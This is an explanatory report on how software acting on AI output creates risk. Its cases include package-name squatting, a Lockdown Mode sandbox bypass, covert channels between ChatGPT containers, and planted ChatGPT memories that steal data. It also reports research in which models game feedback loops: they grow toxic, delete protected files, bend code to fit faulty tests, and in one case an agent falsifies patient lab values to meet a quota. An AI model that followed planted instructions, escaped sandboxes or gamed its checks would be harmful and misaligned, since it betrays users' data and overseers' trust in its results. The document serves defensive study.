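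These percentages are rough, because each rests on 10 or 20 attempts and the full attack on coding assistants used a single project. The researchers kept harmful files away from the public, so they did not find out whether malware scanning by GitHub or the marketplace would have stopped a real attacker. They cite other research in which simple techniques got past such scanners. They did not build the botnet in their title, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control, but an attacker might build one this way.

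Most of the companies Spira and colleagues contacted said the problem was not their responsibility. GitHub said that people can register unclaimed names by design, and attributed the risk to the models and to assistants that trust what they download. Anthropic classed the report as model behaviour in other companies' products. OpenAI and Cursor said their bug bounty programmes excluded it. OpenClaw's policy treats a skill as trusted once the user has installed it.

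Google filed a bug but didn't promise a fix. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, agreed that altered names were a risk. It said it was considering reserving the riskiest names and having assistants look up a skill before installing it.

Most of these replies make sense for the company's own component. GitHub can hardly stop people from opening accounts, and a model's developer does not control what another company's assistant does with a command. But the attack works through the connections between components, and no company in the exchange took responsibility for those.

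### An HTML preview that got around Lockdown Mode

An obvious response is to take the tools away. OpenAI offers something close to this in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that makes ChatGPT much closer to an adviser, for people who handle sensitive information. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it limits or turns off live web access, images in replies, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise plans and extended it to personal accounts from June 2026.

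The purpose is to stop attackers from stealing data through prompt injection. A user might upload a document with a hidden instruction to collect private details from the conversation. The attacker can use those details only if they leave ChatGPT, usually in an outbound request, which is a message that software sends to another computer to fetch something. A web address can have text attached to it, so even a request for a picture can carry private data to whoever runs the other computer.

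Lockdown Mode limits these requests, but OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the mode does not keep injected instructions out of the material the model reads. The Decoder, a technology news site, called it a band-aid because a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still lead to a wrong answer.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, nonetheless liked the design because its limits are fixed rules. An attacker who can fool one AI model may also be able to fool a second model that checks it, but a fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the text is. Willison also inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

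The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a way around Lockdown Mode that the security company Check Point published in November 2026. When ChatGPT writes a web page, the application can show a preview inside the chat, which requires running the page's HTML and JavaScript. It runs them in a sandbox, a closed-off area that is supposed to keep the page away from the user's login data and block contact with outside computers unless the user agrees.

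The weakness was in how the sandbox handled popup windows. The application intercepted direct attempts to open one, but the sandbox's underlying permissions still allowed popups. Check Point found another way to open them, and pages in those popups escaped the restrictions of both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode. In the desktop application, an attacker could extract chat data without the user clicking anything. An attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT. The popup could also display a fake update notice that led the user to download malware.

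The model only output text, which Lockdown Mode allows. OpenAI had switched off the features that most obviously connect ChatGPT to the outside world, but the preview, a display feature, still ran code.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, about seven weeks before the news came out. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes the fix only as additional server-side safeguards that disable the workaround, so it is unclear whether OpenAI removed the sandbox's permission to open popups or just blocked the path Check Point had used. If it only blocked that path, anyone who found another could still use the permission.

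The preview had a separate flaw. A week before Check Point's disclosure, a company called Parameter Labs showed that an attacker could take over someone's account through a link to a shared conversation if the victim clicked the preview once. The code in the page then ran with the victim's login. Running model-written pages inside an application that holds private conversations seems hard to do safely, even for a company that has thought about the danger.

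### Isolation

Isolation means running the output somewhere with little to damage and no way out, such as a sandbox. If it works, it protects against errors and attacks that nobody has thought of, because it does not depend on recognising harmful code. But designers have to close every way out, and they miss some.

ChatGPT acts as an agent when it uses its tool for running code, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The environment where the code runs was supposed to have no direct connection to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported another overlooked way for data to leave, a hidden path through which a single malicious prompt could have leaked messages and uploaded files.

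The isolation also weakened another safeguard, which is that ChatGPT should ask the user before it sends data to an outside service. According to Check Point's explanation, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the model operated as if the environment could not send anything out, so the leak triggered no warning or request for approval. OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, and there was no sign that anyone had used it maliciously.

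In September 2026, Check Point Research's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* disclosed a hidden channel between different users' ChatGPT accounts. The channel resembles the covert channels that Lampson worried about in 1973.

Even perfect isolation protects only the systems and data outside the isolated environment. NanoClaw, one of the personal assistants in the HalluSquatting tests, runs each agent in a container, a sealed environment with its own files. Its developers told Spira and colleagues that the attack had stayed inside the container, as designed, but that anyone who gains access to an agent can take all the data it can reach. An assistant that reads its owner's messages may already have most of what a thief would want. If the container keeps files between sessions, hostile instructions can also persist there, much as they can in saved memories.

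Sandboxing also has a practical limit, because people ask for code to use it, and most useful code eventually has to work with real files and accounts. A programmer can test a program in a sandbox and then install it on the company's server, along with whatever packages it names.

### Lists of approved packages

The simplest remedy for invented names is to compare every name with a list. Some methods do this before or while the model answers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* compared seven methods. Retrieval, which looks up relevant information and gives it to the model along with the question, had the best result, cutting the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Always choosing the most probable next word lowered the share to 19.3%. DoLa, a technique meant to make language models more factual, raised it to 32.3%.

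*PackMonitor* proposes a stricter approach that blocks any package name not on the list of existing packages while the model is still writing it. This can in principle reduce invented names to zero, even if the model has not learned which packages exist.

Checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is safe. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the package passes any check against the current registry. A list made before the attack would still catch it, unless the list updates automatically. To be protected, a company needs a list of packages that someone has examined, and has to block its computers from installing any others.

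Limiting programmers to a company's list of approved packages takes work and slows them down. They will often want packages too new to be on the list, and the GitHub results suggest that models guess worst on recent projects. An approved package can also be the wrong one for the job, or become harmful in a later version. The company's list doesn't protect a student at home who pastes a command from a chatbot into her terminal.

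To reduce the risk, Spira and colleagues suggest that registries and code-sharing sites register names that models are likely to invent and redirect them to the real project. This would work best where models repeat the same wrong address. It would not cover everything, since a model gave about 30 different addresses on average for each recent project, and one model gave 91 for a single project. The researchers also suggest forbidding different owners from using the same project name. That would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would be a major change for GitHub, where people routinely copy a project under its original name to work on it.

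### Treating output as untrusted input

An old rule in web development is to treat text from strangers as data unless there is a good reason to run it. If someone types HTML into the name field of a form, a well-made site displays the characters instead of running them. The same rule can apply to text from a model. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, included "improper output handling" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models.

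The rule applies even to a model its developer trusts, because the receiving program cannot distinguish a good answer from a mistake or the result of a prompt injection.

Vanna.AI's developers could have had the model choose a chart type and two columns from a fixed list and let the library's own code draw the chart, so that no model-written plotting code ran. This resembles the low-bandwidth oracle and has the same drawback, because users can only get the charts that someone thought of in advance. ChatGPT could have shown a web page's code as plain text, with no preview. That would have prevented both preview flaws, but users would have had to open their pages somewhere else, possibly with less protection.

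Checks of this kind are good at catching output in the wrong form, such as a script where the program expects a number. They are much less effective against output that is well formed but has the wrong content. An invented package name can pass as a valid name, and so can the command that installs it. If the user asked for a working program, the receiving software cannot treat the whole answer as inert text and must rely on isolation or someone's judgement.

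Developers also have to know where the output goes. OpenAI treated model-written pages as untrusted, so the preview had a sandbox. The accounts department's formula had no such protection because the people who built the payment system did not know an AI model would write formulas for it. Data-flow tracing, which follows a piece of text from program to program, can help find systems like this one that receive model output.

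### Asking a person first

Many coding assistants ask for permission before they run a command, which adds a human decision where there would otherwise be none. This safeguard is weaker when the person pays less attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure alone does not show how many requests users approved without reading. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too.

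In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code proceed without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work well for a slow mistake, such as a badly planned change to a program, but a harmful package can do its damage within a second of installation.

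Sometimes the software makes this choice for the user. Spira and colleagues found that the coding assistant Cline by default approved commands that run Python programs, so the user never saw a request for approval. The preview flaw in ChatGPT's desktop application could be triggered without a click, so the user had nothing to approve.

Reading the command may not be enough either. Someone who has forgotten who owns a GitHub project cannot tell that the command names the wrong owner, and the address looks normal. She would have to look up the project's page, where she could copy the correct command and would not need the model's answer.

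Another model could read some of the code before it runs. In the tests with personal assistants, GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused. The hidden code still ran in 4 of its 10 attempts, compared with every attempt by the Claude models once the skill was installed. A review that stops six attacks in ten helps, but an attacker whose skill reaches thousands of computers would still succeed on many of them.

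Spira and colleagues consider it increasingly impractical to rely on people to check, because agents are spreading and becoming more autonomous. That is a fair point about agents, but when a model only gives advice, a person has to copy the command and run it, so she has a chance to look up the name first. The approval figures for Claude Code don't show how often people do that, because they measure how often people click "approve".

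## Scores and text that automated systems act on

A program can act on an ordinary score or sentence from a model without running it as code. The program may compare the score with a cut-off, or publish the text and send the reactions back to the model.

### A cut-off of 0.70

Suppose a model estimates each loan applicant's chance of repaying, and a bank's software approves everyone who scores at least 0.70. The software approves an applicant who scores 0.71 but rejects one who scores 0.69. The much larger difference between 0.71 and 0.99 doesn't affect the decision.

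The bank may have a good reason for its cut-off. If it earns €300 when a customer repays a loan and loses €700 when she doesn't, its expected profit is 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of repayment. That is zero at *p* = 0.70. The bank expects to lose €10 on the applicant with 0.69 and to gain €10 on the one with 0.71. The model gives the two applicants nearly identical estimates, and they are worth almost the same to the bank, but the software rejects the first and approves the second.

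Small errors therefore matter only near the cut-off, where they can reverse the decision. Suppose an update to the model lowers every score by 0.02. If the scores of 10,000 applicants were spread evenly between 0.50 and 1.00, the update would turn 400 approvals into refusals. Each of those 400 scores would still look plausible to anyone who checked it. The bank would also struggle to discover the mistake later, because an applicant who never gets a loan cannot show that she would have repaid it.

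### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether the supplier of such a score is only an adviser. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, predicts whether someone will repay a loan by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

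After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the Court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its business partners, and that the partners made the decisions.

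The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating a score already counts as such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

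The CJEU answered yes on 7 December 2023, in what Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as its first interpretation of Article 22. It went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
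3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases.

The Court thus considered whether the agency produced the score automatically and how the score affected the bank's decision. Article 22 still applies to the score when a bank employee signs the refusal, if the score played the determining role.

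The Court also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If scoring were only a preparatory step, OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. She might be able to demand it from the lender, but lenders generally don't have it. Each company could truthfully point to the other, much as GitHub, the model developers and the makers of coding assistants did over HalluSquatting.

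SCHUFA had a point, though, because lenders choose their own cut-offs, so the agency does not control the outcome alone. A score of 0.69 would be good enough for a bank that approves at 0.65. Awkwardly, the judgment makes an agency's legal duties depend on how strongly its customers rely on its scores, which the agency may not know. The judgment gives no figure for how often a lender must depart from the score before its reliance stops being strong.

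Scoring that meets the three conditions is unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. The safeguards include a right to have a human intervene and a right to contest the decision. The National Law Review reported that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

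### Explanations, and a proposal to rewrite Article 22

A second ruling dealt with what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that without one late phone bill she would have scored 0.72 instead of 0.69.

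The ruling also limits the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used against OQ. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wider contract exception would make more automated decisions lawful, but it would not change the Court's view that a score can be a decision.

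The member states seemed reluctant to change Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text left the change out. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the package's separate AI rules on 7 May 2026, but in June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said that the two parts of the package had "diverged sharply". The change to Article 22 was then still a proposal.

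### Text that comes back as input

A bank's software uses each credit score once. In other systems, a program uses the model's output, measures what happened and includes the result in the model's next prompt. The model then generates a new output aimed at a better result. Its weights stay the same, so any change in its behaviour comes from the prompt.

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues tested such loops by having GPT-4 revise tweets to increase engagement, such as likes and replies. The tweets also became more toxic. In other tests, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says it occurs when helpfulness is higher in a later round *t* than in the first, R_h(*t*) > R_h(1), but safety is lower, R_s(*t*) < R_s(1).

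Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment on the same list of topics with four models, and tried several remedies. Goal Priority is an instruction to put safety ahead of performance. LCO, their own method, first has the model list three to five safety rules for the task. It then generates several candidate tweets, combines and rewrites them, and picks one that balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate breaks the rules, it stops. The table shows the share of runs in which toxicity tended to rise from round to round:

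| Model | No remedy | Goal Priority | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

Random drift would raise toxicity in about half the runs, so the effect is small in GPT-3.5 and large in Llama. The upward trend without a remedy was statistically significant for all four models. The plain instruction did slightly better than LCO for two of them and much worse for the other two. LCO uses a toxicity score to choose between candidates, so it works against a harm that someone has thought to measure but may do little about others.

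GPT-3.5, not a real audience, rated how engaging each tweet was, so the experiment shows what a model does when it tries to get high engagement ratings from another model. All four models are also very old now.

This loop resembles the bank's cut-off because the model only writes a tweet, just as the credit model only calculates a number. In a deployed version, a script would post the tweet. A tweet slightly ruder than the last one doesn't look harmful, just as 0.69 doesn't look like a refusal. The harm comes from the trend across the whole series, which can't be seen in any single tweet.

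A loop can also get text past a cut-off without improving it. Suppose a script has a model rewrite an application until a scoring program gives it at least 0.70. If the versions are equally good and score 0.69 on average, with independent random errors and a standard deviation of 0.02, one attempt passes about 31% of the time, and at least one of five passes about 84% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that choosing among many outputs can exploit a scorer's mistakes even if the model doesn't change.

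Wahi adds that an error of the same size in every score is harmless when a program picks the highest-scoring output, because the ranking stays the same. Such an error can do harm when the program uses a fixed cut-off, as in the case of the 400 refused applicants.

### When the score stops measuring quality

In the tweet experiment, the tweets may really have become more engaging, with toxicity as a side effect. Sometimes the target measure becomes unreliable. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model marked each essay and gave advice, and another copy rewrote it. The copies repeated this five times, and 23 paid annotators separately marked the results.

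When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, its marks climbed well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated marks, but the human marks for its later essays rose too.

Wahi describes a similar failure in a production system. A revised prompt raised the pass rate an AI judge gave the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new wording led the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at identifying defects. Such a prompt applies to every later input, so it keeps inflating the pass rate until someone notices.

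### Newer models

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are several releases old but much stronger than the models above. The models wrote programs, and a script ran each program against test cases and returned one test that the program failed. In each of 184 problems, the researchers had swapped the expected answers of two tests. If the task were to double a number, the expected answers might be 10 for an input of 2 and 4 for an input of 5, so a correct program would fail both tests.

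All six models in the study solved fewer problems after this feedback than before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over eight rounds, but kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 would break a program after a wrong test and often repair it after a correct one. In most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong tests seemed to make sense. This reinterpretation is harder to spot than a line of code that just returns the answer the test requires.

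Training can make models more or less vulnerable. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks raised the number of such errors in a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 229 to 855. When the researchers included wrong feedback in the training data, the number fell to 85. The model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become too reluctant to accept correct feedback.

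The feedback can also be a customer's rating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) put records of past actions and their ratings into the prompts of seven models, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied what had earned good ratings even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. A service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent whose soothing replies had scored well told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

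The researchers wrote these records by hand to encourage the shortcut, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary ratings would mislead a model. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later tested 11 models in the same four fields and found the same problem. Unsafe answers became much more common once the models could use a memory of earlier cases, and warnings in the prompt helped only a little.

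Developers can also train a model on an audience's reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small models on the messages that simulated customers, voters and social media users preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. Some of the large relative increases started from a low base. For example, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

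A model tuned for engagement can still improve on other measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers tuned for engagement over 15 cycles, with close monitoring. Engagement rose, and violations of instructions fell by 78%. That figure measures how well the model followed instructions, not how the extra engagement affected users.

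### When a person reviews the output

The GDPR requires human review as a safeguard in many cases, but the SCHUFA case suggests that review may change little, since banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. This doesn't prove that bank staff deferred to the score, because careful staff who looked at everything might have refused most of the same people. Cases where the score and the rest of the file support different decisions would better show whether staff defer to the score.

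A reviewer can change the outcome if she knows something the score leaves out. Suppose the applicant with 0.69 has just started a permanent job, and the credit agency's data are three months old. An employee who sees the new contract and has the authority to approve the loan has a reason to do so, but one who sees only the score and the 0.70 cut-off can do little except confirm the refusal. Lenders that were SCHUFA's customers generally did not have the factors behind the score, so their staff could not have checked how it was calculated. The explanations that the 2025 ruling requires would help if they reached the reviewer as well as the applicant.

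Review also works better when the reviewer has not followed the work as it developed. In the essay experiment, Jane Pan and colleagues had a second copy of the judge mark each GPT-3.5 essay without seeing the earlier exchanges. Its marks stayed close to the human ones, while the judge that took part in the rewriting gave inflated marks. When that judge and the author saw different amounts of the history, the judge's marks no longer differed from the human ones by a statistically significant amount. These reviewers were AI models, so the result is only suggestive for human reviewers.

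Reviewers need the original data too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a screening script admitted patients to a clinical trial if their lab result was 10.0 or lower. Thirty patients qualified, 25 others had 10.5, and the agent was told to invite at least 50. An agent based on Minimax-M2.7 decided that the 25 results were probably typing errors and replaced them with values between 5.1 and 7.5. A reviewer who checked only the screening would have found that every invited patient met the cut-off.

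Unlike that agent, an advisory model cannot edit files, but it could produce the same result by recommending the "correction" to an employee with a quota to meet. Across the benchmark's 40 scenarios, violations ranged from none in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% of runs for Grok 4.20.

Approving each output in turn is a weak check on a loop, because each tweet is only a little worse than the one the reviewer just approved. Comparing the tenth tweet with the first would reveal much more. The essay annotators marked essays individually, never two from the same sequence, but the researchers still found the decline by comparing the marks across rounds.

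## Saved memories that steer later sessions

In the tweet experiment, a script put the model's earlier output straight into its next prompt. An assistant with a memory feature does much the same over weeks or months, and the text it reuses may be one line from a conversation the user has forgotten.

### How ChatGPT's memory works

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The software around it provides memory by storing text and adding some of it to later prompts, alongside the user's new question.

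OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. The first version, launched in April 2024, kept a list of short notes called saved memories. ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation, and only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and collects details the user never asked ChatGPT to remember. In June 2026, it introduced a more capable system, based on dreaming, that keeps rewriting a broader account of the user.

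This account can draw on more than the user's own words. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct or delete what they find, but the system selects which details to use in each reply. The system can also use these details to word a web search, so a memory can affect what the model reads as well as what it writes.

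### A harmless note that matters later

OpenAI published pairs of replies to the same question, one with memory and one without. In one pair, a diver asks what to buy so that an underwater camera can control its flash automatically. The reply without memory is a general shopping list, and the diver still has to check which parts fit together. The reply with memory names a flash trigger that fits the diver's Sony camera and its waterproof housing. The remembered text therefore changes what the diver is likely to buy. OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the feature, so they show that memory can have this effect but not how often it does.

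The accounts department's note that the supplier's invoices were routine works the same way. It was true when the chat software saved it. Suppose that five weeks later the employee pastes in an invoice with a new bank account number and asks whether anything needs her attention. The assistant might suggest confirming the new number by telephone if it had no note, but with the note in its prompt, it is more likely to answer that everything looks normal. Someone who had checked the original conversation would have found nothing wrong, because the harm depends on a later question.

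A background process that rewrites the employee's saved memory could also strengthen the note. If she pays the invoice without comment, her chat history will contain one more uneventful payment to this supplier, and the next rewrite may treat it as further evidence that the invoices are routine.

### Rehberger's planted memories

Within three months of the 2024 launch of ChatGPT's memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a prompt injection in a web page or document could make ChatGPT save a memory of the attacker's choosing. He got ChatGPT to remember that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat, and it used these false memories in later conversations, according to a press report quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*.

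Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as a model safety issue and not a security concern. In June he sent a more alarming demonstration, which he describes on his blog in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It combined a planted memory with an older leak that hid data in requests for pictures. The attack worked as follows:

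1. The user asks ChatGPT to read an untrusted page.
2. Hidden instructions in the page make ChatGPT save a memory.
3. The software adds that memory to every new conversation.
4. Following the memory, ChatGPT sends the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker by requesting an invisible picture.

The memory let the theft continue after the conversation ended, so a single visit to a web page affected every later chat until the user found and deleted the memory.

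OpenAI had already introduced a partial defence against the picture leak in December 2023, a check on whether an address was safe to display, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The check ran in the user's own application, so every application needed it. The iPhone version remained vulnerable, and the new Mac and Android versions came out with the same flaw.

OpenAI fixed the data leak in the Mac application in September 2024, but Embrace The Red warned that a website or document could still store any memory. For an advisory model, the remaining flaw matters more than the leak, because a false memory can distort advice without any data leaving the conversation.

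### Planted memories after the 2024 fix

By September 2025, OpenAI had added two restrictions to prevent attackers from using ChatGPT's memory to steal data. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using a connected app such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's web address that came from memory. *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes how its researcher Zvika Babo bypassed both restrictions.

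The first barrier worked in only one direction, because a chat could still read memory and then use a connected app. In Babo's demonstration, the user shared one file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file planted a memory. From then on, whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT first looked up a particular email from the attacker and followed the instructions in it. The second barrier apparently did not apply, since the web addresses were in the email and not in the memory.

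OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding text to a web address, so Babo supplied a set of fixed addresses. The order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the stolen data. Lampson's program used the same principle when it signalled through changes in its speed.

Babo also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. Neither barrier addresses this, because the only output is an ordinary reply to the user.

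OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, and Babo published his findings on 8 January 2026. Radware had told OpenAI that an improved version succeeded 100% of the time, but it didn't publish the number of attempts, so the figure is of little use as a measurement. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to make an attack persist and to extract private information from users' memories.

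Radware showed that a file could still plant a memory a year after the 2024 fix, but not how often this would work on ordinary users, who share different files and have different settings.

### The shared package store

A memory feature keeps each user's notes in that user's account. But in September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research disclosed details of a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts, which used a store that nobody had intended as a memory.

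ChatGPT runs code in containers that OpenAI had cut off from the internet and from other accounts' containers. Because the code often needs packages, OpenAI let every container download them from one internal store. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, explains that the containers' login for this store also let them attach text to a stored package, as a kind of label, and read the labels already there.

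Check Point tested this with two accounts. A container in one account wrote a label, and moments later a container in the other could read all of it. The first container could split longer text across several labels, and the second could reassemble it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point describing the labels as "a shared clipboard between containers".

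The sessions were not isolated even without internet access, because two sessions can exchange information through anything that one can write and the other can read. The package store kept its labels even if every container started out empty, as Lampson's memoryless rule requires. The attacker could collect the stolen text from the store in his own ChatGPT session, without an internet connection from the victim's container.

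To control a victim's session through the store, an attacker first needed the victim to paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a customised version of ChatGPT with malicious instructions in its settings, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). After that, when the victim sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's task from the store, carried it out and left the result there.

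In Check Point's demonstration, the attack made ChatGPT retrieve email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The only visible sign was a "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. Reading the mail required an agent's access. Without connected apps, the attacker could have taken only the conversation and any files or chat history the session could access.

OpenAI confirmed it had taken the package store out of service. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) also reports Check Point's claim that the later break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began with the same shared service. Check Point said it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in.

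### Planted, mistaken and self-written memories

Knowing where a memory came from helps when an outsider planted it for a particular effect, but a mistaken memory can come from the user herself. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone who has returned home from Singapore asks for takeaway food still available that night. ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and lists restaurants there. The memory came from a trustworthy source and was correct when ChatGPT saved it, but it was out of date.

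The 2026 system tries to prevent this by revising old memories, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
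| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, though the newer system still falls well short on all three. The tests measure how well a model uses its memories, which is a different skill from refusing to save one that an attacker has planted. Unless OpenAI has dealt with planted memories separately, a model that follows its memories more reliably will presumably follow planted ones more reliably too.

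Notes that the model writes for itself can influence its later behaviour even when they are accurate and no attacker is involved. The note about routine invoices is one example. Another is OpenAI's sample itinerary for Singapore, where the reply with memory gives low priority to hawker centres (halls of inexpensive food stalls) because the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. The user may want this, but if the preference came from a single complaint about a bad dinner, the assistant could keep steering the user away from such places, and the user would have fewer chances to show that the note was too broad.

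The earlier tests with records of past cases suggest that this kind of influence can be strong. But Shao and colleagues wrote their records by hand, so their tests don't show which notes a model would write itself. To study both the notes and their influence, researchers could let an assistant write its own notes over many sessions, then ask it the same new questions with those notes, with no notes, and with notes from a different user's sessions.

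### Remedies and their costs

Rehberger advised users to review their memories regularly and delete any that look suspicious or wrong. Reviewing them takes time but doesn't make the assistant less useful. It works best with the original list of saved memories, where each memory is a separate item. Most people would notice an item giving their age as 102, but they might miss a small change to the dose of a medicine.

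The newer system shows a summary instead of a list, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers. Some users can switch back, but they lose the newer system's improvements. The better memory is harder to review, because a few dozen short notes are much easier to check than an account that a background process keeps rewriting from years of chats.

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* warned in 2024 that deleting a chat does not erase the memories made from it. ChatGPT can now also draw on the original chat after the user has deleted the memory. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up.

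Expiry would remove memories without anyone having to find them. If every memory lasted 30 days, a planted one could affect a month of conversations at most, unless the user opened the same malicious file again. But a vegetarian would have to mention her diet again every month. Shorter limits for temporary facts, such as a hotel booking, and longer ones for lasting facts, such as an allergy, would reduce this repetition. Old chats would have to expire too, or the background process could recreate the expired memory from them.

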